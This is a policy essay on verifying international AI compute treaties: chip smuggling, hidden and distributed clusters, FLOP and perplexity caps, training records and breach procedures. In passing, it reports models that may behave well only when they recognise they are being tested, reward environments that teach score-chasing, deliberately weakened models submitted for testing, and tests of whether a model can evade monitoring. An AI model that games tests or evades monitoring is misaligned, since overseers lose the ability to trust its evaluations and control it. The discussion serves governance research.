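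Outsiders can reconstruct some of this trade. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Kondi's work shows that smuggling leaves a paper trail, but investigators may need years to find it.

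A government can also help the smugglers. China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its chief to obtain advanced chips, partly by helping companies smuggle them, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026). China never agreed to the American export controls, so this doesn't show that it would break a treaty it had signed. But its intelligence service now has experience moving chips secretly, and inspectors would have to assume it could do so again.

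### What the missing chips could train

At its 16-bit peak speed and 40 percent utilisation, one H100 running for a year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

About 80 chips would therefore reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and MIRI's draft treaty bans training above that size. The chips would fit into ten servers and cost $3.2 million, at the $40,000 each given in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. They are only 0.0004 percent of the world's stock, so no balance sheet could show that they were missing, and a ban at that level has to rely on other evidence.

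If 1 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents went missing, those 200,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That is enough for 25 training runs at a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, each taking about two weeks. The stock has probably grown a good deal since May, since Epoch AI found that capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the total would now be above 30 million, and 1 percent of it could perform almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

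*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets the standard that a warning should come before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. A hidden cluster this fast might finish training a model before inspectors found evidence of the training, so to meet that standard they would have to notice the missing chips or the construction work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* treats a small hidden stock of chips as unavoidable and estimates how much harm it could do. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, take joint control of the supply of new chips, and move existing ones to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, reports the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and governments could trace many of the others through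 the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group calculates that a state that hid all of the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive strategic advantage.

The group expects such slow progress because the covert project has so little compute. It assumes the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The project would therefore have 0.5 percent as much compute as everyone else uses for AI research, and that share would shrink if the world kept adding chips under inspection.

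But 500,000 H100-equivalents could still perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, which is 60 times a cap of 10²⁶. A project too far behind to win a race could therefore still breach a treaty by a wide margin. Tracking 98.5 percent of chips might be enough for an agreement meant to stop either side from gaining dominance, but not for one meant to prevent anyone from training a particular kind of dangerous model. The estimate of a decade also depends on how many of the legal researchers' methods leak to the secret ones, which the AI Futures Project can only guess.

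The estimate will also become outdated as chips and algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers, and neither side could still check the deal. The work in the scenario is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two.

### Registration and location

A registration rule makes it an offence to own a large cluster of chips without reporting it. Inspectors who find an unregistered cluster don't have to prove what it was computing, which could be impossible if its operator had erased everything. MIRI's draft treaty requires registration for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s.

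Once owners have registered their chips, inspectors need to know whether the chips stay where they are supposed to be. A location check can measure how quickly a chip answers a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is no more than about 100 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

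Nvidia plans to require such checks from foreign companies that rent out its chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), but has given no start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles and may contain dozens of data centres. The checks could therefore expose smuggling across borders, but would do little to catch a government that moved chips from a declared site to a secret one nearby. The low accuracy might make the checks more acceptable to armed forces.

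### Training on scattered chips

Tracking chips seems a better use of effort than looking only for secret data centres, because a developer may not need a large building. In distributed training, many small groups of chips each work on a different part of the data and share their updates over a network. A party could try to keep every group too small to register. MIRI's treaty already banned this, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger training run.

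MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examined how much the registration rule affects such a scheme. MIRI built a simulator from published experiments to predict how well distributed training would work at untested scales. In the simulation, adding a memory limit to the existing limit on computing power nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a leading model and required five times as many groups of chips.

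A determined government might pay twice as much. The number of groups matters more, because each needs a place, power and maintenance, and someone could discover any one of them. If each group independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered in a year, the chance of at least one discovery that year would be 33 percent with 4,000 groups and 86 percent with 20,000. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of groups, and considers it highly unlikely that one could stay hidden given whistleblowers, inspections and an initial count of chips. That conclusion depends on a simulation and on the treaty's other rules working as planned, but having more groups raises the chance of discovery whatever the exact figures.

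Most people's computers and phones could stay outside the rules. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the AI Futures Project estimates that training one such model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The first figure is less reassuring for a treaty with very low limits. If a leading model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the decentralised run took about 3 × 10²³, which is below MIRI's ban but about 30 times the size at which a run must be reported.

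### Buildings and electricity

A concentrated cluster is easier to find because it uses so much electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment roughly double a data centre's power use beyond that of its chips. A hidden cluster of 200,000 H100s would therefore need about 280 megawatts, comparable to the output of a medium-sized power station. Satellites could photograph its substation, cooling equipment and construction work. The 80 chips that could break MIRI's ban in a year would need only about 112 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply.

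A state can make a data centre less obvious by putting the chips in an existing factory whose electricity use already looks normal, dividing them among several sites, or using newer chips that do more work per watt. The worst case the AI Futures Project considers is a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply the power without drawing on the public grid.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a site once they know it exists. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Listing every site is much harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public information on more than 500 systems built or planned around the world and estimated that this covered only 10 to 20 percent of the total. Most of the missing systems were presumably poorly documented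 rather than secret. A researcher who finds an unlisted data centre therefore can't treat it as suspicious, though an inspector could under a treaty that required registration.

Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can combine their images with intercepted messages and purchase records. IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, and that the Commerce Department track where American chips are sold. Neither measure requires an agreement, so both could start before negotiations do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about satellite images, and treats them and public information as supplements to stronger methods.

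### Informants, interviews and spies

Iran's nuclear programme shows how much outsiders can learn from people and secret sources. In 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier. Both plants were still unfinished, so there was time to respond. A state can build a data centre faster than an enrichment plant, and if the building already exists, the state only has to install the chips.

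*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. Each could in principle detect both hidden sites and hidden work at known sites. All three have precedents and need little new technology, so they could be ready long before secure chips or network taps. But nobody can say how well they would work, because there is no way to calculate the chance that an engineer will report an employer, as there is for the chance that an inspector will find a false segment in a random sample.

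That chance depends partly on the treaty. Someone who reports a secret government project to foreign inspectors may be committing treason at home. MIRI's draft offers informants rewards and safe harbour, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board also recommends protection for whistleblowers. A government that is cheating won't provide that protection, so informants need a confidential channel to the inspectors and perhaps a way out of the country. The Security Council set a precedent in 2002, when it allowed inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and to help their families leave with them.

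Inspectors can interview employees separately and look for contradictions. Engineers who claim to have spent a year maintaining an inference service should agree about which models it ran and when it failed. Better lie detection might help one day, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that governments could abuse it.

A tip becomes much more useful if inspectors can act on it quickly. MIRI's treaty would let the United States and China order challenge inspections, at random or at a place they suspect. Random visits are unlikely to find a secret site because it isn't on any list to draw from. Most useful challenges would therefore start with intelligence or an informant. If the inspectors found one small group of chips, its network connections might lead them to the others, although its operators could use false traffic to hide the links.

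Secret intelligence is also hard to share. A government that learned of a hidden data centre from a spy may not want to reveal how it knows, and other countries can't easily check its claim. A challenge inspection partly solves this, because the accuser only has to name a place for inspectors to check.

The more people a secret project involves, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. Iraq needed thousands of workers for its programme, and a large AI project would need builders, electricians and technicians as well as researchers. But AI agents already do a growing share of AI research, and a government could choose the few human researchers still needed for their loyalty. The builders and technicians could still report a building full of chips, but they might not know what the chips were training.

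## What a true and complete record of training still does not show

Suppose every developer has declared every training run, however small, and every declaration is true. A rival government would then know how much computation went into each model and where and when it was trained, but it would still have to find out what the models can do and how they behave in use.

### The same capability from fewer FLOP

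Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. It places models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. At that rate of gain, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. A training run that once needed about 8,000 H100s for a year would then need about 220 for the same time.

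*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of the rate from 3 to 60 times a year.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ | Time until it takes only 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

If methods improved sixfold a year and nothing slowed that progress, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model after about two and a half years while staying within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of MIRI's draft treaty and declaring every run truthfully.

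The yearly factor may not apply to small runs, because many improvements work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is four times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A developer who shrank a run to fit under a cap would lose part of the gain from such improvements.

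Small experiments do show slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using methods and datasets published in each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to a factor of 44 in six years, or a little under two a year.

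The breakdown also shows why a declared token count is a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Two developers can declare the same number of parameters and tokens, and therefore the same FLOP, even if one has much better data. Even an inspector with access to both datasets might have to train small models on each to find the difference.

A treaty can somewhat slow the improvement of methods by limiting compute for experiments as well as for the largest runs, because some new methods require training large models (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025).

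### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took much less, and outside estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research.

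Outside analysts have to work from indirect evidence, and their estimates for Anthropic were mostly too high. A treaty partner relying on such estimates might wrongly accuse a developer of breaking a cap.

Overestimating training compute also makes a developer's methods look less efficient than they are. Suppose analysts think a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train when it took 10²⁶. A cap of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, meant to prevent such models, would permit them. A secret project using the same methods would also need only a third as many chips as inspectors were looking for. True declarations would correct these errors, so they would be valuable even to a government that cared only about capability.

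The disclosure matters for existing law because California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone could miss capable models and had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. If methods improve sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress.

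backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The AI 2040 plan, for example, would publish research methods on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. The post adds that Anthropic's figures include post-training, so the missing compute isn't there. But another user replied that the statement covers most of the models and that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

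The alarm seems slightly premature. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP still needs 8,000 H100s for a year, drawing about 11 megawatts. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in two years an equally capable model would need only about 0.3 megawatts, and inspectors would have to consider far more buildings.

### Gains outside the large runs

A model can improve a great deal while its pre-training entry stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A complete record would list the post-training runs, but some entries would be very small, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, according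 to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Using more computation to run a model can also improve its results. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem on 10 percent of its attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. This takes 20 times as much inference computation as a single attempt, but it does not change the weights or the training record.

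Better tools have a similar effect. Developers can write a program around the model that lets it search files, run its own code, read the error messages and try again. They can keep improving that program without starting a training run.

Experiments are harder to interpret. If the record includes even the smallest ones, an inspector can see that a team trained 300 tiny models in March, but not which of them the team learned something from.

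These limits matter more when AI systems do the research. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the trained model can run on only a few. A model that could automate AI research might therefore improve methods rapidly through inference alone.

Deleting such a model would not reassure a rival. Even the largest open models fit on an ordinary drive, and Barnett argues that a state that had destroyed every copy might be unable to prove it. A training record would not provide that proof, although it can show when the model came into existence.

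Companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. This share is one of Anthropic's three indicators of the pace of development, along with the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Even people inside a company find the evidence hard to interpret. After its October assessment, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

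### What a six-week training delay achieves

Anthropic's slowdown shows that the dates of training runs can mislead. In November 2026 the company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making models behave as intended). A rival reading an accurate log might conclude that Anthropic had given up six weeks of progress.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a much smaller effect from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one run but did not stop its research. Staff and AI agents can use the six weeks to find better methods, so the postponed run makes up much of the lost time.

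In the same model, a waiting period before a company can use new AI models for research has a larger effect. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

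Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. The two sets of estimates share the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so their rough agreement isn't evidence for those assumptions.

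A two-week restriction on the use of a model could delay dangerous capabilities several times as long as a six-week gap before a training run would. A training log would clearly show the gap, but not compliance with the restriction.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

Developers could limit a measured property of the trained model instead of limiting what goes into training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

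After pre-training, testers give the model a text it has not seen. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The testers note the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, and calculate

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Log-perplexity is another name for cross-entropy loss, which researchers also call pretraining loss when they measure it after pre-training.

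Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

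In a treaty, a limit on perplexity would have an advantage over a cap on FLOP because it would not become looser every year. Better data or a more efficient method lowers a model's perplexity even when the compute stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do when models answer nearly every question correctly.

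OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of its own code and published the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.732, the score of OpenAI's unreleased November model, to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer pace and almost a year and a half at the older one. Some of the acceleration might be an artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test data, as Mowshowitz notes.

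Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −90 for each. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130 shorter ones, the first model's log-perplexity is 0.90 and the second's is 0.69, which appears to be inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

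### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and praising the measure as a research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit, partly because it does not capture reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the evidence, which combines OpenAI's log-perplexity figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI's original index combines many benchmarks into one scale.

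| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

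A company can also make its perplexity worse on purpose while giving up almost nothing. It could change how it adjusts the weights near the end of pre-training, or add a second training objective, and then recover the lost performance during reinforcement learning. In an extreme example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read training code and data to catch subtler ones, and might not agree on what counts as cheating.

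Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to manipulate downwards, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. That argument assumes the developer has customers, but a government hiding a military model has none and could submit a deliberately weakened version for testing.

Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models and more intensive reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Among four recent Anthropic models, those with larger and stronger base models did better in the company's automated tests for misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Four models from one company can't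 settle the question, especially since the best score may reflect good behaviour only during tests.

Better pre-training also makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk.

Larsen and colleagues share some of Kaplan's concerns and think post-training alone might turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even a flawed standard would slow some progress and companies could amend it later. They would favour it much more if it also restricted improvements in training methods. A treaty between rival states would be slower to amend, and its auditors would need the kind of access that makes negotiations difficult,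 so the limit looks more useful as an addition to compute records than as a replacement for them.

### Testing the finished model

A capability test covers everything that contributed to a model's performance, including post-training and any tools the testers supply. But testers get a result only after the model exists, when someone could already copy or steal it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests shouldn't be the main trigger for a pause, because nobody knows all the risks to test for.

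A score also depends on how the testers set up the model. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic used its best internal configuration for its own model but only the public one for OpenAI's, so the three-point difference may reflect the setup. A capable model can also score low because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, so only a high score proves what a model can do.

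This problem is growing for capabilities that a treaty would need to measure well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Tests and training records can at least make up for some of each other's weaknesses. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A rival that tested only public products would have missed the internal model. A complete training record would show that it existed and when its training ended, so inspectors would know to ask for it.

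Kaplan proposes combining several measurements. Pretraining loss would give an early warning, and a capability index would cover the model after reinforcement learning. Other tests would check whether the model can evade monitoring. Companies would track how much AI speeds up their research and how involved people remain, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. The proposal is more complete than a limit on FLOP or perplexity, but it also gives rival states more measurements to dispute.

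### Behaviour and purpose

A training log records what the developer did to a model, but nobody can reliably predict from it how the model will act in a situation the developer never tested. The log therefore doesn't show whether a capable model is safe or dangerous.

A complete training record would give an inspector every reinforcement learning environment, but the inspector would still have to find faults that the developer's own staff had missed. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. Kaplan warns that one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways, and some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

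In his November essay, Amodei says the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the risk of misuse depends on their safeguards. A training record provides evidence of how carefully developers trained a model, but very little about the other factors.

Evidence on safeguards has to come from the model in use. Anthropic's indicators include how well its staff can oversee AI agents' actions and intervene in them. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that the share of development done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance.

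A training log also does not show what a model will be used for. A company that wants to repair software flaws and an army that wants to exploit them could each train a model to find them, and the two training logs could be identical. A declaration includes a stated purpose, but even an honest statement describes only the owner's plans on the day of filing.

Cankaya, who designed the network taps for checking data centres, considers total FLOP and the share of compute spent on training too coarse. Both figures could stay the same if a developer switched from training a medical model to one for cyberattacks. Identifying the code and data would reveal the switch, but it would not show what a general-purpose model will eventually do.

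### Why compute limits remain useful

Compute is counted mainly because it can be. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that compute has served as a reasonable proxy for capability because it can be quantified, detected and denied to others, and because few companies make the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends compute thresholds as a pragmatic but indirect measure of risk. Thresholds are objective and let governments intervene early. For example, an inspector can object to a planned run of 10²⁷ FLOP before it starts, when there is no model to test.

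Despite the warnings about better methods, Barnett builds a proposed regime around such thresholds. The thresholds work as long as dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models below the limit remain harmless. Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict research to keep both conditions true for more than a few months.

Without such restrictions, the parties could lower the cap as methods improved. At a sixfold yearly gain, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. By then, 37 H100s could reach the cap in a year, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them. Capability tests can help the parties decide how fast to lower the cap, but they don't help inspectors find small clusters.

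A treaty could also take account of computation at the time of use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a measure of the form

a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute),

where a and b are weights. If they were equal, ten times as much inference would count the same as ten times as much training. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and it would be awkward to enforce, because a developer fixes the training compute of a model once but can increase the inference compute whenever it likes.

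*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening but aren't enough for governance on their own. A treaty could require inspectors to test any model whose declared training run exceeds a threshold, and use the results to set what the owner may do with it. Inspectors would also have to test some models below the threshold, or they might not notice when better methods had made the threshold too high.

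## From a discrepancy to a finding of breach

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the earlier example, but its model and data account for only half of that. The developer may have gone through the data twice, left chips idle or trained a second model in secret. The mismatch alone can't justify an accusation, so a treaty needs a procedure for finding the cause and a rule about who decides whether there was a breach.

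### From query to response

The procedure usually begins with a request for clarification, which a state must answer within ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires the state to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, because AI developments can spread quickly.

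An explanation is useful only if inspectors can test it. If the developer says it trained on the data twice, it should produce the log of the order in which the model processed the data, so that inspectors can repeat part of the second pass. The treaty should also specify how large a discrepancy justifies a query. Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6 percent in allocation reports even with strong auditing, so a smaller difference would prove little.

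If the explanation doesn't resolve the discrepancy, the other side can request a challenge inspection. Under MIRI's draft, the host must open the site within 24 hours of approval. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. They could stop someone from trucking servers out, but they couldn't stop an operator from erasing the chips' memory. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

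| Step in MIRI's draft | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Any party | None |
| Explanation | Accused state | 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | United States and China together | None for approval, 24 hours for access |
| Finding of breach | United States and China together | None |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, call for sanctions | United States and China together | None |
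| Sabotage or military strikes | Any party, with a later review | None |

The draft calls the measures in the last row "protective actions" and treats them as a last resort, except in emergencies. To take them, a party needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It doesn't have to prove intent separately, because the draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above the limits has that aim.

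### Who decides

The United States and China form an Executive Council that can act only by consensus. This could work well when both suspect a third country. But if China suspects the United States, the American government can block both the inspection and a finding of breach. China would then have to judge the evidence alone and choose between doing nothing and acting without the council.

A joint commission, which American and Soviet negotiators used for several nuclear treaties, has the same weakness. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the United States said it violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989.

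An international body can outvote the accused state. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, but only three years after an opposition group had exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids some of this delay by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could go further by giving the United States and China each a fixed number of inspections that the other can't veto.

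The AI 2040 plan has no council of this kind. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country regulates its own companies while everyone can check what the others are doing. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it.

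The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace that kind of bargaining with rules. It argues that a government would hesitate to make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would settle disputes. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group would welcome a better structure, and that even without one the plan would improve on the current situation. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign.

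### How quickly a finding has to come

A finding is timely if

reporting delay + inquiry + response < time the cheater needs.

Suppose a developer secretly starts a 90-day run on 100,000 declared chips, and its next report contains a discrepancy. The accused state takes the full five days to explain. Approving an inspection takes two days, gaining access takes one, and the inspectors and judges need three weeks. The table compares a report every two weeks with a single report at the end of the run.

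| Event | Two-weekly reports | Report after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Report arrives | Day 14 | Day 90 |
| Explanation due | Day 19 | Day 95 |
| Inspectors enter | Day 22 | Day 98 |
| Finding of breach | Day 43 | Day 119 |
| State of the run | 48 percent complete | Finished 29 days earlier |

Reports every two weeks during a training run let the other side demand a halt before the developer has a finished model. If the only report comes after the run, the developer has by then had the weights for a month and could have copied them anywhere.

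Even the faster timetable would be too slow to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the run would pass on day 29. The treaty could require the developer to pause a disputed run as soon as its explanation is due, when the run has used about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the accusation were false, the pause would have left 100,000 chips idle for 24 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $115 million, so the treaty might have to provide compensation.

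Larger clusters leave inspectors less time to act. A comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. Reports filed every two weeks would arrive too late, so inspectors would need to monitor continuously or find the chips before the run started.

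Chip registers can also be too slow. MIRI's draft requires an update every 90 days, so a state that secretly moved 100,000 H100s just after filing one could complete the whole 90-day run before the next was due. The draft also requires 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer, but a state moving chips secretly would ignore that rule.

After finishing a run, the cheater may still need time to turn the model into a decisive advantage. If that takes a year, a finding on day 119 leaves about 11 months for a response. If the model can immediately speed up AI research, there may be much less time. A month-long inquiry might also be quick enough in the first year of a treaty but too slow in the tenth. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that accumulated chips would speed up any race after a treaty collapsed.

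The three weeks allowed for inspection and judgement are probably also too short, given how long the disputes over Krasnoyarsk and Iran lasted. Deadlines would help only if missing one had a consequence, such as an automatic inspection when an explanation is late.

### How often an alarm would be right

Imagine a monitoring system that detects 95 percent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of reporting periods without one. That sounds accurate, but breaches may be rare. Suppose 1 percent of periods contain a breach. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 contain one, and the system catches 95 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 periods. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

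P(breach | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

An alarm therefore raises the probability of a breach to 16 percent, which is 16 times what it was before, but the accused is still probably innocent. That probability justifies questioning the accused, but it is far too low to justify attacking a data centre.

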